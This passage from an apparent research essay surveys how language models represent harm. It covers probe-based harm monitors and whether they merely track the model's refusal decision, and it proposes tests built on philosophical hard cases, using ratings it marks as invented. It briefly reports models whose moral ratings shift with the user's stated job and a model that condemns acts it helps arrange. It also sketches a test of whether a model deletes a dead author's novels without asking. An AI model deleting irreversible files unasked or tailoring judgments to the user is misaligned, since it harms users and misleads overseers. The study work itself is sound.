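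An "unsafe" label in XSTest means that a well-designed model should usually refuse the request, and Tsatsos treats it that way. A harmful request often doesn't lead to a harmful reply, and a harmful reply may never lead to an injury. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of 6,000 requests had a "malicious" label, but only 509 of the 6,000, or about 8%, drew a harmful reply from any of seven models.

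A probe might also be detecting the model's plan to refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests for this with requests that some of its 15 models refused and others answered. A score that reflects only the request should be much the same in both groups of models, while one that reflects the plan to refuse should be higher in the models that refuse. The paper's measure of this difference is 0 for a score that ignores the model's decision and about 0.45 for a direct estimate of how likely the model is to begin its reply with a refusal.

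A harm score taken at the end of the request was largely independent of the model's decision (0.04). The same kind of score taken just before the reply was less independent (0.23), and it caught more harmful requests mostly because it followed that decision. On requests that the researchers had reworded to disguise their nature, linear probes at the earlier position had an AUC of 0.81, while a text-only classifier using a standard measure of sentence meaning instead of keywords reached 0.79. The probes had a clear advantage only when the rewording added a persuasive justification to a harmful request, and they needed 2,000 examples of each class to achieve it.

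Models may also use different information to refuse a request than to judge an act. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the two in OLMo 3, an open model with released copies from different stages of training. The model could distinguish moral from neutral text during pretraining, before anyone trained it to refuse. Its judgments of right and wrong drew on much of this moral content, while its refusals depended on a single, narrower signal of harm. About three-quarters of what drove refusal was unrelated to the moral content.

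The main test covered one model and 42 matched pairs of requests. A Llama model seemed to use broader moral content when refusing. But if the main test's result holds for other models, a probe that predicts refusals could miss most of what a model has learned about harm, including anything relevant to the hard cases.

Some studies test for harm more directly by using descriptions of events instead of requests. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes for six moral themes, including care and harm, by contrasting moral sentences with neutral ones. Such a probe might detect moral language in general. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) made a better contrast by comparing short stories about care with stories about other themes, such as fairness and loyalty. A direction that separates these stories has to distinguish harm from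 other kinds of wrongdoing, but it doesn't have to distinguish being worse off from being in a bad state.

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) examines posts by people who might hurt themselves, rather than forbidden requests. In four small models, probes did best in the last few layers, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.82 on one collection and 0.92 to 0.97 on another. They tended to miss figurative posts and to flag posts by mental health campaigners, who use the same vocabulary without being in distress. Flagging the campaigners' posts is much the same error as flagging harmless requests that sound harmful.

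A concept of harm should also represent who the victim is. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a representation in 25 models that scores mistreatment of the model, such as gaslighting, above suffering the other speaker describes. The gap remained when the researchers rewrote the scenarios so they could apply to anyone. But *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested a similar direction in three models and found the pattern depends on the layer. In some early and middle layers of the largest model, harm aimed at the model scored highest, but from the middle layers onward, harm aimed at a coworker or the user usually scored higher.

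Models therefore seem to encode something about whom an act is aimed at, but no single direction represents it consistently. The victims in these scenarios exist at the time of the act, so none of these studies shows how a model would represent someone who doesn't, such as the dead writer or the Early Child.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information in a representation that the model never uses. A postcode is a fairly good guide to household income, so a statistician could predict incomes from the addresses on letters, even though the postal worker who sorts them may pay no attention to income. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation may hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers don't use.

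*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in experiments that probes could reliably recover a grammatical property from a model's representations even when the model couldn't use it for its task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies with mixed results. One used a probe to alter a model's representations and concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Another removed properties such as parts of speech from the representations and concluded that probes don't always identify features the model uses.

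Some philosophers define representation partly by use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses one such criterion, proposed by Harding, under which a system represents something in carrying out a task only if it uses the information for that task. By this criterion, a probe alone can't show that a model represents harm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probe results as hypotheses and testing them by changing the model's internal state.

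*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke representations into smaller features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Many of the features a probe relies on may therefore help it predict the model's behaviour without helping to produce that behaviour.

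There is some causal evidence that directions linked to harm can affect what models do. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model's representations along a "harmfulness" direction can make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along a separate "refusal" direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgment about harm. Shah and colleagues also found that a push along the direction shared by their 55 probes greatly reduced harmful replies.

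But a successful push doesn't show which concept the direction represents. In the toy example with five numbers, a push along the probe's direction raises all five at once. It would make a model call harmless acts harmful whether the model judged harm by suffering or by whether someone was worse off. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to change one feature without changing the other, which is difficult when the two change together in nearly every available example.

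## Using the hard cases to test models

The four hard cases separate features that occur together in ordinary examples of harm, so a model's answers to them could help show which features affect its judgments of harm.

Nobody seems to have tested language models on all four kinds of case. Searches of preprints and the wider web found no such study, so the test described here is only a proposal. Existing tests only touch on the subject. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses more than a hundred statements about values, including that people should feel some moral concern for future generations who cannot speak for themselves, and that protecting heritage sites is a responsibility to both past and future. A model can agree with both statements and still give inconsistent answers about whether burning the novels harmed their author.

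### What each account predicts

These predictions concern the writer, the worker, the early child and the child who never exists. They leave out the infertile couple, who are victims on nearly every account of harm.

| What harm consists in | Manuscript | Dust | Early Child | Empty Cradle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being worse off than otherwise, if only experiences count | No | Yes | No | No, unless never existing scores zero |
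| Being worse off than otherwise, if desires count | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless never existing scores zero |
| Being in a listed bad state | No | Yes | Yes, if the hardship includes pain, disease or the like | No |
| Falling below a minimum | Depends on what has a minimum | Yes | Depends on the minimum | No |
| Being worse off than before, or badly off | Doubtful | Yes | Only if parts of the life are bad in themselves | No |
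| Changing inwardly for the worse | No | Yes | Perhaps, through later hardships | No |
| Having one's well-being adversely affected | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

A model's answers across several cases can narrow down which account of harm they fit, though no single case can settle it. If a model classifies the Manuscript and the Dust as harm but not the other two cases, its answers resemble those of a comparative theorist who thinks desires matter. If it classifies the Dust and the Early Child as harm but not the Manuscript, its answers are closer to Harman's list.

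Every account counts the Dust as harm, so that case is mainly a check. A model that misses it may treat only immediate distress as harm, or may not have learned what the powder does to lungs. A "yes" to the Empty Cradle would be more surprising. The model might be scoring never existing as zero, but more likely it has counted the couple's loss as the child's. A model that finds harm in all four cases doesn't fit any of these accounts well, and may be responding to wrongdoing or to alarming words.

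### One pair, from wording to score

A minimal pair is two test cases worded alike except for the one feature under test. In the Manuscript, that feature is whether the writer is alive. But a living writer could find out about the burning and be upset, so both versions have to rule this out:

- Ana finished two novels and asked her cousin to publish them. He promised. Ana then *lost touch with him* and never learned what became of the novels. He burned the only copies.
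- Ana finished two novels and asked her cousin to publish them. He promised. Ana then *died* and never learned what became of the novels. He burned the only copies.

Each version also needs a harmless control with nearly the same words. Changing "publish" to "burn" is enough, because the cousin then does what Ana wanted. The researcher asks how much burning the novels harmed Ana, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). The average ratings below are invented to show the arithmetic.

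| What happened to Ana | She asked him to publish | She asked him to burn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost touch | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Died | 55 | 15 | 40 |

Comparing only the "publish" versions, Ana's death lowers the rating by 15. But in the controls, where nobody thwarted her wishes, the word "died" raised it by 5. Subtracting each control gives a better estimate of how much her death matters:

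(55 − 15) − (70 − 10) = −20

A consistent hedonist would have a difference of 0 in both rows, since Ana feels nothing either way. A desire theorist who accepts posthumous harm would have a large difference in both. Someone who thinks that a person must exist at the time to be harmed would have a large difference in the first row and none in the second. The invented result falls between the last two views. The individual ratings would show whether the model gives a dead person's wishes two-thirds of the weight of a living person's, or follows one view in some runs and the other in the rest.

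Testing a model on the Early Child requires two versions that differ in whether the child already exists, much like Parfit's two medical programmes. In the first, a pregnant woman ignores her doctor's advice to take a pill for two months. In the second, a woman ignores her doctor's advice to wait two months before conceiving. The child has the same disability in both. Under the comparative account, only the first version involves harm, while under a list of bad states, both can. In the controls, the doctor's advice is mistaken, and following it would have made no difference to anyone's health.

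In the Dust, the illness starts either next week or in thirty years, with the same severity and length, and the control uses a harmless powder. In the Empty Cradle, the missing child would have been either happy or in constant agony. If the rating of harm to the child is the same in both versions, the quality of the missing life isn't affecting the rating.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) lists other details that affect people's moral judgments, including what the agent intended and knew, whether the harm was inevitable, how severe it was and whether the agent acted or failed to act. Both women in the Early Child pair ignore advice because, if one skipped a treatment and the other conceived, the pair would also compare an omission with an act.

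One story about novels can't represent all harm to the dead. *Posthumous harms* mentions other acts that many people count as harming the dead, such as speaking ill of them, using their bodies and overturning their projects. Each could be the basis of another set of four texts. If the effect of death had a standard deviation of 15 points across thirty stories, its average would have a margin of error of about 5 points, and asking about the same story a thousand times wouldn't reduce it.

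### Four ways to measure the response

A rating is easy to collect, but a model may use the scale in habitual ways, such as avoiding numbers above 90. Forcing the model to choose between two acts avoids this problem. Suppose a neighbour can save only one of two authors' papers from a fire. One author is dead, and the other is alive but will never hear about it. The researcher presents the options in both orders and records how often the model chooses each.

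For the Dust, the researcher could adapt a method from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another amount one to sixty months later, and estimated the later amount at which they would be indifferent. The researcher could replace the dollars with days of illness. If a model is indifferent between preventing 10 days of illness now and 40 days in thirty years, it gives each later day a quarter of the weight of a day now.

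Choices are useful here only if they are consistent. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no ranking for a theory of harm to explain. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models' choices among violations of seven moral principles form a consistent ranking, and found that some models' choices don't yet.

The third measure is a probe score. A researcher trains a linear probe on ordinary harms, runs the four texts about Ana through the model and subtracts the scores in the same way as the ratings. Each score is w · x + b, so the constant *b* cancels out:

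w · [(x_died, publish − x_died, burn) − (x_lost touch, publish − x_lost touch, burn)]

The choice of threshold therefore doesn't matter. If the word "died" adds the same amount to both scores in its row, that amount cancels too. This measure requires access to the model's internal numbers and has the usual weaknesses of probes.

The last measure is what the model does in a task where nobody mentions harm. For example, a user asks it to free up space on a family's computer. The files include two unpublished novels and a note from the author asking for them to be published. The author has died in one version and lost touch with the family in the other. The researcher counts how often the model deletes the novels without asking. *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, by Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota, studies people's conduct in a similar way. It uses the dictator game, an economics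 experiment in which one person decides how much money another receives.

Tests need to measure a model's conduct separately from its stated judgments, because the two can differ. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 stories about acts that are taboo but harmless. GPT-5 consistently condemned such acts, yet it often helped when someone asked it to arrange one. It always refused in a control scenario with openly malicious intent. Helping with an act it condemns isn't necessarily a failure, since a person might also disapprove of eating a dead pet but think it is the owner's business. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes other research in which models' decisions differed from their stated moral positions.

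The dead dog study also found that the models' judgments of wrongness depended on how bothersome an act seemed rather than how harmful. A researcher who asked a model only whether burning the novels was wrong could therefore learn very little about its judgments of harm.

### What could spoil the test

A model that recognises the Early Child can repeat what Parfit and others have written about it. Such an answer would not show how the model would judge an unfamiliar case, so the stories need new wording and settings.

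Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) show in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* how misleading familiar wording can be. They altered a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research to change its meaning. For example, a man who "took a shortcut on the course during the marathon in order to win" became one who "ran on the course". Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

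The average human rating of the marathon runner rose from −2.51 to 1.22, while the rating from a mini version of GPT-4 went from −3.8 to −3.9, as if he were still cheating. Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings of the original and altered versions correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.99 for GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings of the original scenarios also correlated with people's at 0.99, so a test that used only those scenarios would have suggested near-perfect agreement.

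These results probably overstate the problem for current models. All four models are older than today's leading systems. Llama 3.1 and a version of it trained on psychology experiments responded more to the changes than GPT-4 did. The prompt also included rated example scenarios, which may have encouraged the models to match patterns. But the experiment is a good template for testing models on the hard cases because the altered scenarios keep most of the wording while changing the meaning.

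Another check is to give a model both the textbook version of a case and a disguised one. If its answers differ, the model might have been repeating a memorized answer to the textbook version. But people are inconsistent too. Doolabh and colleagues' readers, for example, were inconsistent about the teenage mother and Depletion cases.

Emotional words can also distort the scores. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The harmless controls help because they also contain words such as "died" and "burned". They don't fully solve the problem, since "died" might have a stronger effect in a story that also contains a broken promise.

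The form of the question also matters. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Small edits to the text had little effect, but changing the point of view or asking for the verdict before the explanation systematically changed whom the models blamed. Judgments were least stable in borderline cases, and all the hard cases except the Dust are probably borderline. 404 Media reports on a study in which models tended to answer "no" when asked whether they approved of particular moral choices. A researcher can cancel out this tendency by asking both whether Ana was harmed and whether she was unharmed.

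### Who is asking

Models' answers can also depend on who the user appears to be. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested this in 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each conversation, the user mentioned having one of twenty jobs, such as judge, teacher or debt collector, and discussed the work in four morally neutral messages. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong one of ten acts was, from 0 to 100. Each combination of model, job and act appeared in 30 conversations.

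GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by up to 36.2 points depending on the user's job, and Gemini's varied by up to 21.7. GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing when the user had certain jobs, such as judge or debt collector. For breaking a promise, the act most relevant to the Manuscript, the user's job accounted for 43% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's ratings and 46% in Gemini's.

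Those percentages don't show how large the differences were. Gemini's ratings of killing averaged 99.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.45, yet the user's job accounted for 11% of that variation. Fourie and colleagues also had no neutral condition for comparison, because in trial runs even a generic introduction led the models to assume the user had some profession.

A test of the hard cases could present each pair to the model with several kinds of user. If a user's job raises the ratings of all four texts about Ana by 10 points, the subtraction removes the increase. If the job only affects how much a promise changes the model's ratings, the effect will remain, and the researcher has to report it.

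Tests should also record refusals and hedged answers. These made up only 102 of the 12,000 replies, but they were concentrated on the more debatable acts. The ratings that Fourie and colleagues recovered from hedged replies were lower than the others, so omitting them would have made the models look stricter. In a much smaller exploratory study, *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), some dilemmas that mentioned people's identities drew less confident answers and more answers without a verdict. The study had only 31 responses from one small model, too few to determine which identities matter.

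### The nearest existing evidence

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with people using the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with nine statements, which measure two attitudes. Impartial beneficence is a willingness to do the most good for everyone, even at a personal cost. Instrumental harm is a willingness to harm some people to help a greater number.

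Each model rated each statement ten times under six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. A model that always answered "7" would score 7 half the time and 1 the other half, averaging 4 with a standard deviation of 3. Marraffini and colleagues discarded averages with very high variation, which left 25 of the 30. The figures for people come from an earlier sample of 282.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
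|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Nine of the eleven models with usable scores for instrumental harm rejected it significantly more strongly than people did. The smaller models strongly favoured impartial beneficence, as Marraffini and colleagues say most models did, but GPT-4 matched the human average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus were below it. All these models date from 2023 and 2024. The scale also measures views on when harm is justified, whereas the hard cases test what counts as harm. A model could reject every trade-off that sacrifices innocent people and still have any of the concepts in the prediction table.

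Zhu and Lazar give a more hopeful picture of models' moral reasoning. They used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had graded models' free-form answers against these checklists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own checklists, and another model judged how much of the philosophers' checklists these covered.

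On 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's checklists captured 89% of the human content, and its free answers captured 71%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 88% and 68%. So models may be able to list considerations that they leave out of an ordinary reply. For instance, a model might list the fact that the Early Child would not otherwise have existed without that fact affecting its rating.

However, checklists from Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, captured 86%, more than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models score about the same, so the measure may be rewarding long lists of general points, and listing a consideration is easier than deciding how much it matters. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human lists broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Flaws in the human lists therefore probably caused some of the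 models' earlier failures.

*Story Imprinting* (2026), the study closest to the Early Child, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one character defends a moral position and another questions it. Half of these characters give priority to future generations and half to people alive today. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt, link each one to a university. In one version, the future-focused characters come from elite universities and the others from less prestigious ones. A second version reverses this, and a third assigns the universities at random.

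The experimenters then asked 16 questions about moral priorities and collected 100 answers to each. They also gave the model 24 pairs of invented charities and had it choose one from each pair. In one pair, the choice was between monitoring for new pathogens and distributing malaria nets.

| GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stories | 25.2% | 16.3% |
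| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters focus on the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters focus on the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The three sets of stories differ only in the universities' names, so a model's stated view of future people can depend on details unrelated to the arguments. The results also support using more than one measure, because when the universities were assigned at random, the stories barely changed the share of future-focused answers but raised the charity figure by 53 points.

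Two of the 16 questions are close to the hard cases. One asks whether merely possible people matter as much as actual ones, and the other asks whether ethics is fundamentally about benefiting and harming particular people. But neither asks whether a specific act harmed anyone, and the reported percentages combine answers to all 16. The benefits of the charities that help people now are also easier to measure, so choosing malaria nets might reflect a preference for good evidence rather than less concern for future people.

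### What would count as a right answer

The prediction table can show which account a model's answers resemble, but not whether those answers are right. A developer who wants to train a model on the hard cases needs a standard for judging whether answers are right.

One option is to match the majority view, which surveys can measure. This fits Anthropic's wish for Claude to use ethical words in their ordinary sense. Matching the majority is easiest where people already agree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models chose the same patient as most people in clear cases, where human agreement typically exceeded 90%, but often chose differently from the majority in controversial ones.

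Most people may also care less about future victims than a developer would like. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports surveys in which 47–61% of respondents gave priority to people alive now, while 18–34% preferred to treat future people equally. In eight studies with 6,866 participants, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found that only about 20% showed equal concern for all future generations. These studies measured people's priorities, not their concept of harm, but a model trained to match ratings could easily learn both.

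Another option is to match the whole spread of human ratings, which would preserve the kind of disagreement that PluriHarms found. This can conflict with matching the majority. Suppose 70% of people say the executor harmed the writer. If a model always outputs "harm", it matches a randomly chosen person's answer 70% of the time. If it reproduces the spread by outputting "harm" in 70% of conversations and "no harm" in the rest, the match rate falls to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

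The same arithmetic may partly explain a result in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein, 2026). GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. A model can achieve this by always giving the popular answer, but those answers would show little about how much people differ.

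It would be odd for a model to match the spread of human answers by varying its own, since two users with the same question could get opposite verdicts by chance. The model could instead tell each user that about 70% of people see harm, but that only describes opinion. The spread also includes answers from people who misread the question.

Following the best theory would make a model's answers more consistent, and it is the only one of these standards under which most people could be wrong about harm. But philosophers don't agree on which theory is best, and every account in the table has results that many people find hard to accept. If a developer chose badly, the model would repeat the mistake everywhere, and D'Alessandro's argument about procreation shows that even a plausible theory could lead to extreme conclusions.

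The remaining option is for the model to express uncertainty and act cautiously. That seems the most honest response to a real dispute, but current models may not be very good at it. On *MORU*, a benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty, ten models scored between 67.6% and 84.4% overall. They did well on minimizing harm but were all weak on intellectual humility and taking precautions with unfamiliar kinds of beings.

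It isn't always clear what caution requires, either. It is clear in the computer task, because keeping two novels has almost no downside. But if a prospective parent asks whether to wait, advising against conceiving now could mean that a child with a good life never exists, and saying nothing could mean that the child who is born has a harder life. A model can also appear humble by saying that philosophers disagree about everything, so a good test would check that it is uncertain about the Manuscript but not about the Dust.

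A developer can use different standards for different measures. Human ratings seem a reasonable guide to how a model should use the word "harm", while caution makes more sense for irreversible actions such as deleting the only copy of a novel. Nearly everyone accepts the same answers for the Dust and the harmless controls, so it would be sensible to grade those first. If a model counts harmless powder as having injured the worker, its answer on the Early Child will be weak evidence of which account of harm it has learned.
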